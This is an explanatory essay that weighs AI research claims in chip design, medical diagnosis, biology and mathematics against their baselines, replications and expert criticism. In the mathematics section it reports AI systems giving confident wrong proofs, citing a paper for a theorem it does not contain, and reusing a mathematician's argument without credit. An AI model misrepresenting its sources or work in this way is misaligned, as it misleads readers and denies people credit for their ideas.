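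Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated the task as a game. A neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a simpler program then arranges the small logic gates around them. The network gets a reward only at the end:

reward = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

The network learns through repeated attempts to make layouts that get a higher reward. The reward is calculated from quick estimates. To find the real timing and power use, engineers have to run the layout through commercial design software, which can take up to 72 hours. They can also train the network on other chips first, which is called pre-training. For the main results, the network was pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks, or sections, of Google's own chips.

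The paper's main claim was that the method took under six hours and made layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human experts in all key metrics. The results for five blocks were more mixed. The slowest signal was less late in the AI's layout than in the human one for all five, but for three of them the AI's layout had a greater total delay, in one case 170 nanoseconds compared with 98. The researchers also wrote that the human layouts took months of work, whereas the preprint had said several weeks.

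One of the referees was Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, a co-author of RePlAce, the academic program that Google used as a baseline. According to Communications of the ACM, he also wrote the commentary that accompanied the paper. He welcomed the result and expected the chip industry to try to replicate it, and his own group then tried to do so.

#### The San Diego reproduction

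Google released code in January 2022, but it supplied two important parts only as compiled programs, which outsiders could run but not read. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) worked out what these parts did and wrote open versions. They also found differences between the code and Google's paper, including that the code started from a rough layout made by commercial software, which the paper did not mention. They calculated that starting from this layout instead of a meaningless one shortened the wires in the finished design by 7% to 10%.

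The main baseline for Google's method was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps every improvement. It also keeps a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), and gradually lowers T so that it explores widely at first and accepts fewer harmful changes later. On the measure that Google's method is trained to improve, annealing scored better in four of six modern test cases. It also did better on all 17 older academic cases. Human experts did better than Google's method on the large designs. Google's method produced less total delay than annealing in four of the six modern cases.

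In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question", AIwire's *Google’s Controversial AI Chip Paper Under Scrutiny Again* (2023) reported. The next day the journal retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Kahng was as well qualified as any referee could be, and he changed his mind after his group spent many months running the method, which referees rarely do.

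*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) went further, arguing that errors in the paper undermined its integrity. It drew on the San Diego study and an unpublished Google study, and mentioned allegations of fraud made inside Google. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replied that Markov had not disclosed that he helped write the unpublished study, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. It also cited a court declaration that the employee who suspected fraud had admitted having no evidence of it.

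#### Pre-training, compute and baselines

Goldie and colleagues had four main technical objections to the San Diego study. It used no pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that had not trained on any games. It collected experience with 26 processes instead of 512, and used 8 graphics processors instead of 16. They also said that it stopped its training runs too early, and that its test chips used older technology, with features of 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's were below 7.

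These were fair points about whether the study had reproduced the method in the paper. The one about pre-training is weaker than it looks, because Google's 2022 instructions said that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than the published ones. The San Diego group ran the experiments again, this time testing the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, whose refereed version dates from late 2025, describes these tests. The group used 256 collecting processes, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7-nanometre designs, but kept to 8 graphics processors, citing advice from Google's researchers.

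One of the new tests used Ariane, the only test chip that Google has made public. The "combined cost" in the table is the estimate that Google's method is designed to reduce. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Method | Combined cost | Wire length (metres) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, pre-trained | 0.761 | 0.94 | 55 hours |
| Google's method, from scratch | 0.772 | 0.96 | 38 hours |
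| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 | 11 hours |
| Commercial software (Cadence) | 0.946 | 0.75 | About 1 minute |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 | Not given |

Google's published run on this chip scored 0.787 on the cost function, where lower is better. The San Diego group got a better score using Google's method, so they probably did not run it badly. Simulated annealing scored slightly better still, produced a layout with 14% less wire, and needed much less computing power.

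The commercial program had the shortest wires despite a poor combined cost, which suggests that the cost is not a very good guide to the finished chip. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 layouts by cost and by final quality. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings scored 0.40 for wire length but less than 0.1 for both measures of delay.

Some evidence favored Google. Its pre-trained method produced less total delay than annealing in six of nine further tests, although annealing produced shorter wires in seven. Pre-training also helped on an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed, but it saved little or no time on the normal version.

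#### Nature's addendum

*Nature* had closed its investigation before these tests appeared. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal arranged a second round of peer review, and an editor told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September *Nature* removed the warning and published the researchers' addendum. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum the same day, along with the pre-trained model and the method's new name, AlphaChip.

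Google's best remaining evidence is its own use of the method. Goldie and colleagues report that the company used 10 of the method's layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google is very unlikely to put bad layouts into products worth billions of dollars, so the method evidently works, but this doesn't show that it works better than the alternatives. Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks without knowing how they had been made. Google's method beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. The test was well designed, but Google ran it, and software licences prevent the company from publishing the full comparison.

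The *Nature* paper remains published in 2026, with its addendum. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of its claims by anyone outside Google. Goldie and colleagues reply that a second team at Google reproduced them before the code was released, and complain that Cheng's group has not shared all of its own test files either. An outside team could settle much of the dispute by running simulated annealing and current commercial software on the five chip blocks in the paper's original table, but Google has not released those blocks.

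## AI claims in biology and medicine, 2025 and 2026

Much of the argument over Google's chip method was about the baseline. In medicine the usual baseline is doctors, and a company testing its system has to decide which doctors to recruit, which cases to give them and what they may look up. Those choices can change the result more than an improvement in the system would. Microsoft published two such comparisons for the same diagnostic system, sixteen months apart.

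### Microsoft's diagnostic system

King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, a 30 June post on Microsoft's AI blog, that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported that this was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint behind the post, describes how Microsoft's researchers turned 304 of the journal's published case records into interactive diagnosis exercises. The participant, a person or an AI system, starts with a few lines about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full record and reveals only what the participant asks for. Another model scores the final diagnosis against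 the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct. Every visit and test adds to a total cost based on US prices.

MAI-DxO is a layer on top of a general language model. The best results used OpenAI's o3. MAI-DxO makes the model play a panel of five doctors: one keeps a list of likely diseases, one picks the tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the costs, and one checks for mistakes.

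| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with cost control | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the doctors therefore came from o3, which anyone could already use. Microsoft's contribution was mainly to get the same accuracy for less than a third of the cost. Microsoft also claimed in the announcement that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. The version that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did, though it cost less per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 against $14,900. A reader of the opening lines could easily have thought that one version was both the most accurate and the cheapest.

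The 20% score came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, most of whom worked in primary care. They attempted cases from the 56 most recent, which the researchers had held back while developing the system. They could not consult colleagues or use search engines, textbooks or AI tools. Shryock (2025), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms physicians on complex diagnostic challenges*, described them as "doctors who have to answer questions with limited resources".

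King and Nori disclosed this restriction further down their post and said it allowed a fair comparison with raw human performance. That is an odd idea of fairness, because a language model has absorbed much of the medical literature in training, while doctors normally look up what they can't remember. Headlines still omitted the restriction. For example, Mikhail (2025), *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, gave the four-to-one ratio in its Fortune headline.

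King and Nori also conceded that the system needed testing on everyday illnesses. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised the same doubt, asking whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses", a reference to the advice medical students get that hoofbeats usually mean horses, not zebras.

The refereed study, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026, dealt with both limitations. According to Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the physicians now had reference materials for the very hard cases, and the researchers added a set of more typical emergency cases.

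| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal* cases, June 2025, physicians working from memory | 85.5% | 20% | 4.3 |
| *New England Journal* cases, October 2026, physicians with reference materials | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases, October 2026 | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

The system's score fell from 85.5% to 83%, which is within the margin of error of about four percentage points for 304 cases. The doctors' score nearly doubled. Reference materials probably explain much of that increase, though different doctors or a different mix of cases could also have contributed. The system's score was therefore a little over twice the doctors', rather than "four times", and less than twice on ordinary cases.

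The refereed version still shows a large lead, and its result is more impressive because the comparison is fairer. But generalists are a weak comparison group for the *New England Journal* cases, which are the sort that puzzle specialists. A family doctor who can't explain a patient's symptoms refers the patient to a specialist.

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), three doctors who work on AI in London hospitals, objected to pitting AI against doctors. They want technology that makes good doctors better. The natural way to test that is to compare doctors who have the system with doctors who don't, and none of the headline figures comes from such a comparison.

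### What a simulated patient leaves out

The gatekeeper answers every question clearly and at once, whereas real patients forget things, contradict themselves and fail to mention important symptoms. The simulation also replaces the physical examination with a written report of one. Some test results were invented, because the gatekeeper made up a plausible result when a player ordered a test that the original doctors had never done. This was a sensible fix, since answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was a dead end.

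A bigger problem is that everyone in the *New England Journal* cases is ill, usually with something rare. Suppose one in 500 patients with a persistent headache has a rare disease, and a system correctly identifies 83% of these rare cases but wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. Among 10,000 patients, it would find about 17 of the 20 rare cases and raise about 500 false alarms, or 30 for each correct diagnosis. The 5% is only an illustration. The real rate can't be measured from cases in which everyone is ill, and it largely determines whether the system would help or harm a clinic.

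OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had already tested an AI tool during real patient visits in 2025. The tool warned clinicians of possible mistakes. Their preprint covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some of the clinicians had the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards. These results come from actual clinic visits, though the percentages are much less striking than Microsoft's and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

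### FutureHouse's Robin

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced its system Robin in May 2025, with a preprint. Robin combines several language-model agents, including some that search the literature and one that analyses data. FutureHouse prompted Robin with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age.

The light-sensing cells of the eye shed their worn-out tips every day, and a layer of cells behind them swallows and digests the debris. Robin's agents proposed that the disease might slow down if those cells swallowed more. They ranked existing drugs that could have this effect and outlined an experiment on cultured cells, which FutureHouse's staff carried out. One compound, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cultured cells swallow more.

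The agents then suggested measuring which genes the compound affected. The staff did so, and Robin's analysis picked out a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. A second round of suggestions included ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which did better than the first. Doctors in Japan have prescribed ripasudil as eye drops for glaucoma since 2014.

FutureHouse reported that the project took about two and a half months, and that Robin had produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans, analyses and figures in the main text. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper in May 2026, a year after the announcement.

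Robin chose and interpreted the experiments and people carried them out, an unusually clear division of labour. The idea itself was less novel, because eye researchers had studied ROCK inhibitors for years and laboratories routinely use one of them, Y-27632, to help cultured retinal cells survive. The 2025 preprint also did not compare Robin's choices with a list drawn up by ophthalmologists or one picked at random from approved drugs. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much of the success was due to Robin's judgement and how much to an assay that many compounds might pass.

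Refereeing can catch a bad control or a faulty analysis, but only a clinical trial could show whether ripasudil slows the disease in people. An increase in the debris that cultured cells swallow does not establish that patients would keep their sight.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist on 19 February 2025. It is a group of agents, built on the company's Gemini 2.0 model, that proposes hypotheses, criticises them and makes them compete. The competition uses the Elo system from chess. Each hypothesis has a rating R, and the expected chance that A beats B is

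1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore means a 76% chance of winning. After each contest the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls.

The judge in these contests is also a language model, so a high rating reflects only the system's own assessment of its idea. Google's preprint reported that answers with higher ratings were more often correct on a set of difficult science questions. This gives the method some support, but those questions had known answers, and nobody knows whether a new hypothesis is correct until someone tests it experimentally.

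Google therefore supplied three laboratory tests, and the one on bacteria got the most attention. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study small pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a particular kind of bacterium. One family of these DNA pieces makes its own heads but no tails. The researchers wanted to know why identical copies turned up in different species, even though a phage can usually infect only a narrow range of hosts. After years of work, they had found that the heads pick up tails from various phages, and that each kind of tail lets the DNA enter different bacteria.

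Penadés and his colleagues had not yet published this finding when they put the question to the co-scientist. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the highest-ranked was correct. Penadés told the BBC he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. The BBC's headline compared the system's two days with the years the scientists had needed.

But much of the answer was already in print. A 2023 paper by Penadés and his colleagues in *Cell Host & Microbe* reported that this family of elements takes tails from phages to spread. *New Scientist* reported that the co-scientist had been given that paper, and Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and the co-scientist had put them together. The new step was that the tails could come from phages of other species. The question was how the elements crossed between species, so this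 was a small inference for a reader who knew that they took phage tails.

This was still a blind test of a sort, because the final answer was unpublished. It was weaker than the protein contest that AlphaFold 2 won, because it had only one question, and the people who wrote it knew the answer and could have steered the system unintentionally. Comparing the times is also misleading, because the researchers spent most of those years discovering the elements and proving how they spread, while the system only produced a guess.

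*Cell* published two peer-reviewed papers in September 2025, one on the biology and the other on the comparison with the AI. The peer-reviewed claim, that the system had arrived at the same hypothesis as the scientists, is well supported but much narrower than the claims in the headlines.

In another of Google's tests, Gary Peltz of Stanford asked the co-scientist for drugs against liver fibrosis, or scarring. It suggested three classes of drug, two of which reduced scarring in small lumps of lab-grown liver tissue. Two other targets, which Peltz chose himself, were unsuccessful. This allows a comparison with a human expert, but two choices by one person are a very small baseline. Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that such drugs were already known to act against fibrosis and that he saw nothing new in the result.

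### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic made stronger claims for its agents. On 23 September 2026 it introduced its own biology group and laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), a post stating that its AI model Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system". The post opened with earlier discoveries that began when somebody noticed an oddity in nature, including CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have turned into the leading tool for editing genes. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might turn out to be a new way to edit genes, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

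The company put a technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, on its website the same day. In it, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe searching 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. All six authors work at Anthropic.

The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions, according to the paper as reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside it, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

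One report described what Anthropic calls array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The system occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. It has three parts: the enzyme, which earlier studies had identified; a partner gene of unknown function beside the enzyme's gene; and then a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. An agent reading the raw DNA wrote that it could see the pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, the agent then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system matched and looked for earlier papers on the pattern.

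Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the phage copies the row of repeats into separate short RNAs. Published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* show that, a quarter of an hour into an infection, up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from the repeats. A phage is unlikely to make that much of something it doesn't use, so the repeats probably have some function.

### What the CRISPR comparison rests on

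In CRISPR, bacteria store snippets of viral DNA between repeats and copy them into RNA. Each RNA guides a protein to matching DNA, and the protein cuts it. ART also has a row of repeats and a set of short RNAs, but it has none of the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and nobody has shown that its RNAs guide anything. According to Constantin, the team acknowledges in the paper that it has no proof yet that the enzyme does anything, or that the short RNAs are what it acts on.

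Anthropic argues for a connection on the grounds that only a handful of known systems share this set of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to do the next experiment but weak evidence about its result, since a handful of examples cannot rule out an exception.

The history of CRISPR supports the comparison, but it also makes the announcement look premature. Japanese researchers reported the unusual repeats in 1987. Others showed in 2007 that the repeats protect bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place. By that measure, ART is at about the 1987 stage, although modern methods should make the remaining work much quicker.

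Many biologists made this objection. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Recul reported that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN the results "don't demonstrate gene editing". Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing", though he too recommended further study.

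The next tests are fairly standard. A laboratory could purify the enzyme and see whether it makes DNA from the ART RNAs, then repeat the test with the enzyme's active site disabled. It could also delete the repeats from a phage and see what the phage can no longer do. Other laboratories can do all this without Claude, because the DNA sequences come from databases. In this respect the claim is much easier to check than the Utah heat measurements were.

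Anthropic has also involved outside groups in other biological claims. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, made and tested proteins that Claude had designed to bind to chosen targets, and the two companies released the sequences and results. As a partner in the project, Adaptyv was not disinterested, but other scientists can use the released data to check the results.

### How much the agents did alone

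Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, an article in Smithsonian magazine, that the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. But people chose the type of enzyme, the database and the software in which the agents worked, and they later decided which reports to follow up. The choice of enzyme mattered a good deal. Yoon and colleagues note in their introduction that bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and RNAs that do not code for proteins, which made these enzymes a promising place to search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and he thinks such AI systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them.

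The narrower claim, that the Claude agents recognised the repeats without being told to look for them, is stronger. According to Yoon and colleagues, the session transcripts show that Claude did this by examining the DNA. This ability is useful because an ordinary search program finds only the features its programmers specified. The researchers also traced it to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Outsiders cannot replicate that part of the study because Mythos 5 is a closed model.

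One good find in 19 reports is not enough to show how reliable the method is. A biologist thinking of using it would want to know how many of the other 18 were also correct.

### The dispute with Mario Rodríguez Mestre

Four days after the announcement, the New York Times reported that an expert at the University of Copenhagen had cast doubt on it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reprinted the story. Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his team had already made the finding and had been sharing its research with Claude.

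Recul reported that Mestre had used Claude extensively while finishing his doctorate and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own. He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic denied using his chats. A similar dispute arose that month over mathematicians' drafts.

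Mestre is a credible claimant because he had worked on this type of system for years. He was first author on papers in 2020 and 2022 that classified bacterial reverse transcriptases and the genes that accompany them. But his evidence on ART was unpublished, and as of mid-October outsiders could not compare it with Anthropic's.

Even if the two findings are identical, that would be only weak evidence of copying, because both searches used publicly available DNA and two competent searches of the same sequences should find the same repeats. A match would matter more for the claim that Claude was first to notice them. Scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, and an unpublished draft doesn't count. But if somebody in Copenhagen had already described the repeats, Claude was not the first to notice them. The A-Lab team's use of the word "novel" raised the same problem.

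Mestre's work could have reached the agents through an employee who read his chats and shaped the prompt accordingly, though he does not allege this. The chats could also have been part of the model's training data. Since the autumn of 2025, Anthropic has trained its models on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user turns this off, so his account settings matter. The session transcripts can't resolve this, because a model may be quicker to recognise something it was trained on without leaving any sign of this in the transcript. It is also quite possible that none of his work reached the agents and Claude found the repeats independently. This seems the simplest explanation, since the agents were reading the DNA itself.

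Anthropic could let an outside examiner check the training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts. It could also rerun the search with a model it trained before he wrote them. Mestre could release dated drafts, which would settle whether he had described the same system but not whether Claude had learned of it from him.

Anthropic posted its paper on bioRxiv on 11 October, 18 days after the announcement, and last modified the blog post on 28 October. The page's summary for search engines and social media now describes "an enzyme system whose function is still unknown". The post's introduction still calls the system novel and states that Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

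## AI results in mathematics, October 2025 to August 2026

A mathematical result should be easier to check than an enzyme or a diagnosis, because checking it requires no laboratory. OpenAI made three prominent announcements about unsolved problems between October 2025 and August 2026. The first claim was false. The theorems in the other two announcements are correct, but mathematicians complained that OpenAI had not credited the people whose ideas the proofs used.

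### Ten problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, often offering small cash prizes for solutions. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution,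 and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing" (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*).

Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil introduced an error when he changed it. GPT-5 was still useful, because it found papers that Bloom, who runs the site, had missed.

People outside the companies made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof of Problem 333 and described it as probably the first of its kind. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. By 4 January he and Price had a solution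 to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Because the team disclosed how many problems it tried, readers could calculate its success rate of 2.5%.

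A literature search that finds nothing can't prove that there is nothing to find. A better test uses problems whose solutions nobody has published.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set up such a test by publishing ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had solved each question in about five pages or less, but had never posted the answers or presented them in talks. Most of the questions were lemmas, minor theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. The organisers put encrypted answers online and released the key about a week later. Anyone could take part with any AI system, and the systems could search the internet.

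In the organisers' own trials, public models produced a confident proof for every question. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, only the proofs for the ninth and tenth were correct. Although the experts who organised the test had tried hard to find unpublished problems, a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed, and an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of a proof for the first. The models failed to fill in the gaps in that sketch.

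OpenAI spent the week running an unreleased model on all ten questions, with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six answers had a high chance of being correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that the company later reduced this to at least five, after experts found that one of the six was wrong. The organisers did not formally grade the answers and could not verify who had done what. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the eleven organisers, asked how anyone could judge how much of such an answer was human.

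The organisers ran every test themselves in the second round. They gave each system ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They accepted only models that the public could use, or harnesses built on them, which are programs that call a model many times, for example to check and improve its drafts. OpenAI was the only company to enter. Three university teams entered harnesses.

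The organisers paid thirty mathematicians to grade the solutions, mostly over two days at Harvard in early June. Two or three of them read each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name to hide which system had produced it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was so sure an expert could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

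| System | Passed | Of these, essentially flawless | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (University of California, Los Angeles) | 5 of 10 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | 2 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | 0 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil failed one problem because of server errors at OpenAI, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed otherwise. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The Moonshot harness, which ran on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed the same five problems as the model alone but cost 41 times as much.

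These scores probably understate what the models could do on a typical lemma. The organisers had tested their candidate problems on slightly weaker models, which solved none of the ten on the final list. OpenAI has since released a stronger model.

The referee reports are more informative than the scores. On a problem from Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that is not in it. The theorem was practically the statement ChatGPT had to prove. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a result as true everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and the organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem by a different route from the human proof and proved something slightly stronger along the way.

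The systems repeatedly failed to credit earlier work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had solved a problem about paper Möbius bands in a 2025 paper, and he contributed a variant of it to the test. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his argument, and two of them did not cite him, even though they reused his labels for the parts of the diagram. A referee, apparently Schwartz, noticed that one solution cited older papers on the subject and found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" there. Williams told Scientific American that in a human's work "one might call it plagiarism" (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Under the grading rules, a correct proof could not fail for bad citations alone.

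The project used unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic to create problems and pay referees. The organisers published the solutions, referee reports and computer logs, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check the grading.

### The unit distance disproof

Suppose you place n points on a flat sheet. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a plain square grid about 2n. In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance, one that occurs unusually often, became the unit. This gives about

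n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C.

The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this would happen for any arrangement of points, and most experts agreed. The best proven upper limit, roughly n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart.

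The proof generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point can be written as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Adding a complex number whose distance from zero is exactly 1 to any point gives another point one unit away, so such a number works as a step. A set of points therefore has many unit distances if many different steps stay inside it.

The steps come from primes that split into two factors, as 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is at distance 1 from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². Each additional prime of this kind multiplies the number of steps but also makes the denominators bigger, so the grid needs to be finer and contain more points.

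Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while OpenAI's model fixed the primes and used larger and larger number systems, in which a single ordinary prime splits into more and more factors. Earlier work by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees an endless tower of suitable systems. Going up the tower, the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the number of points, as the disproof requires. The construction then projects the points of the large system onto the plane.

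Will Sawin of Princeton said people had missed this because anyone who tries one larger number system and keeps adding primes gets exactly Erdős's old bound, and would naturally conclude that the choice of system doesn't matter.

The original proof gave no value for δ, and Sawin showed that 0.014 works. The improvement over the grid is purely theoretical. If C were 1, the new bound would exceed the grid's only when log log n was above about 71, which means n would have more than 10³⁰ digits.

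### Why mathematicians received it differently

OpenAI released the proof with an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering. The same day it released *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), in which nine outside mathematicians gave their own shorter version of the proof and commented on it individually. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that two OpenAI mathematicians had asked him to check the argument because he knew the theory of such towers, and that he was soon convinced. Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, called the original proof "completely valid".

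Tim Gowers of Cambridge wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". He admitted that he didn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, so his opinion is about the paper's importance more than its correctness. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the result as the first from AI that would merit publication in a top journal even if people had found it without AI.

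OpenAI chose the readers and dealt with them directly, without an editor, so this was still not refereeing. But the readers signed their comments, and any number theorist can repeat the check from the published proof. The argument was also short, which helped. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

The outsiders were also free to criticise, and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard pointed out that readers can learn nothing from the result about the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI published its models' success rate on this one problem with different amounts of computing. However, it had found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it did not include a score for the collection in the announcement.

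Wood also complained that the model's paper did not properly cite several closely related ideas already in the literature. Colleagues usually assume that a person who leaves out such references didn't know the earlier work, but they can't assume this of a model trained on that literature. Wang singled out papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, which the model appears to have used, judging by its chain of thought. He asked whether the three had expected their work to help a company produce headline results.

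Wood also believed that the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's solution. She added that, without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to bring the experts together. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

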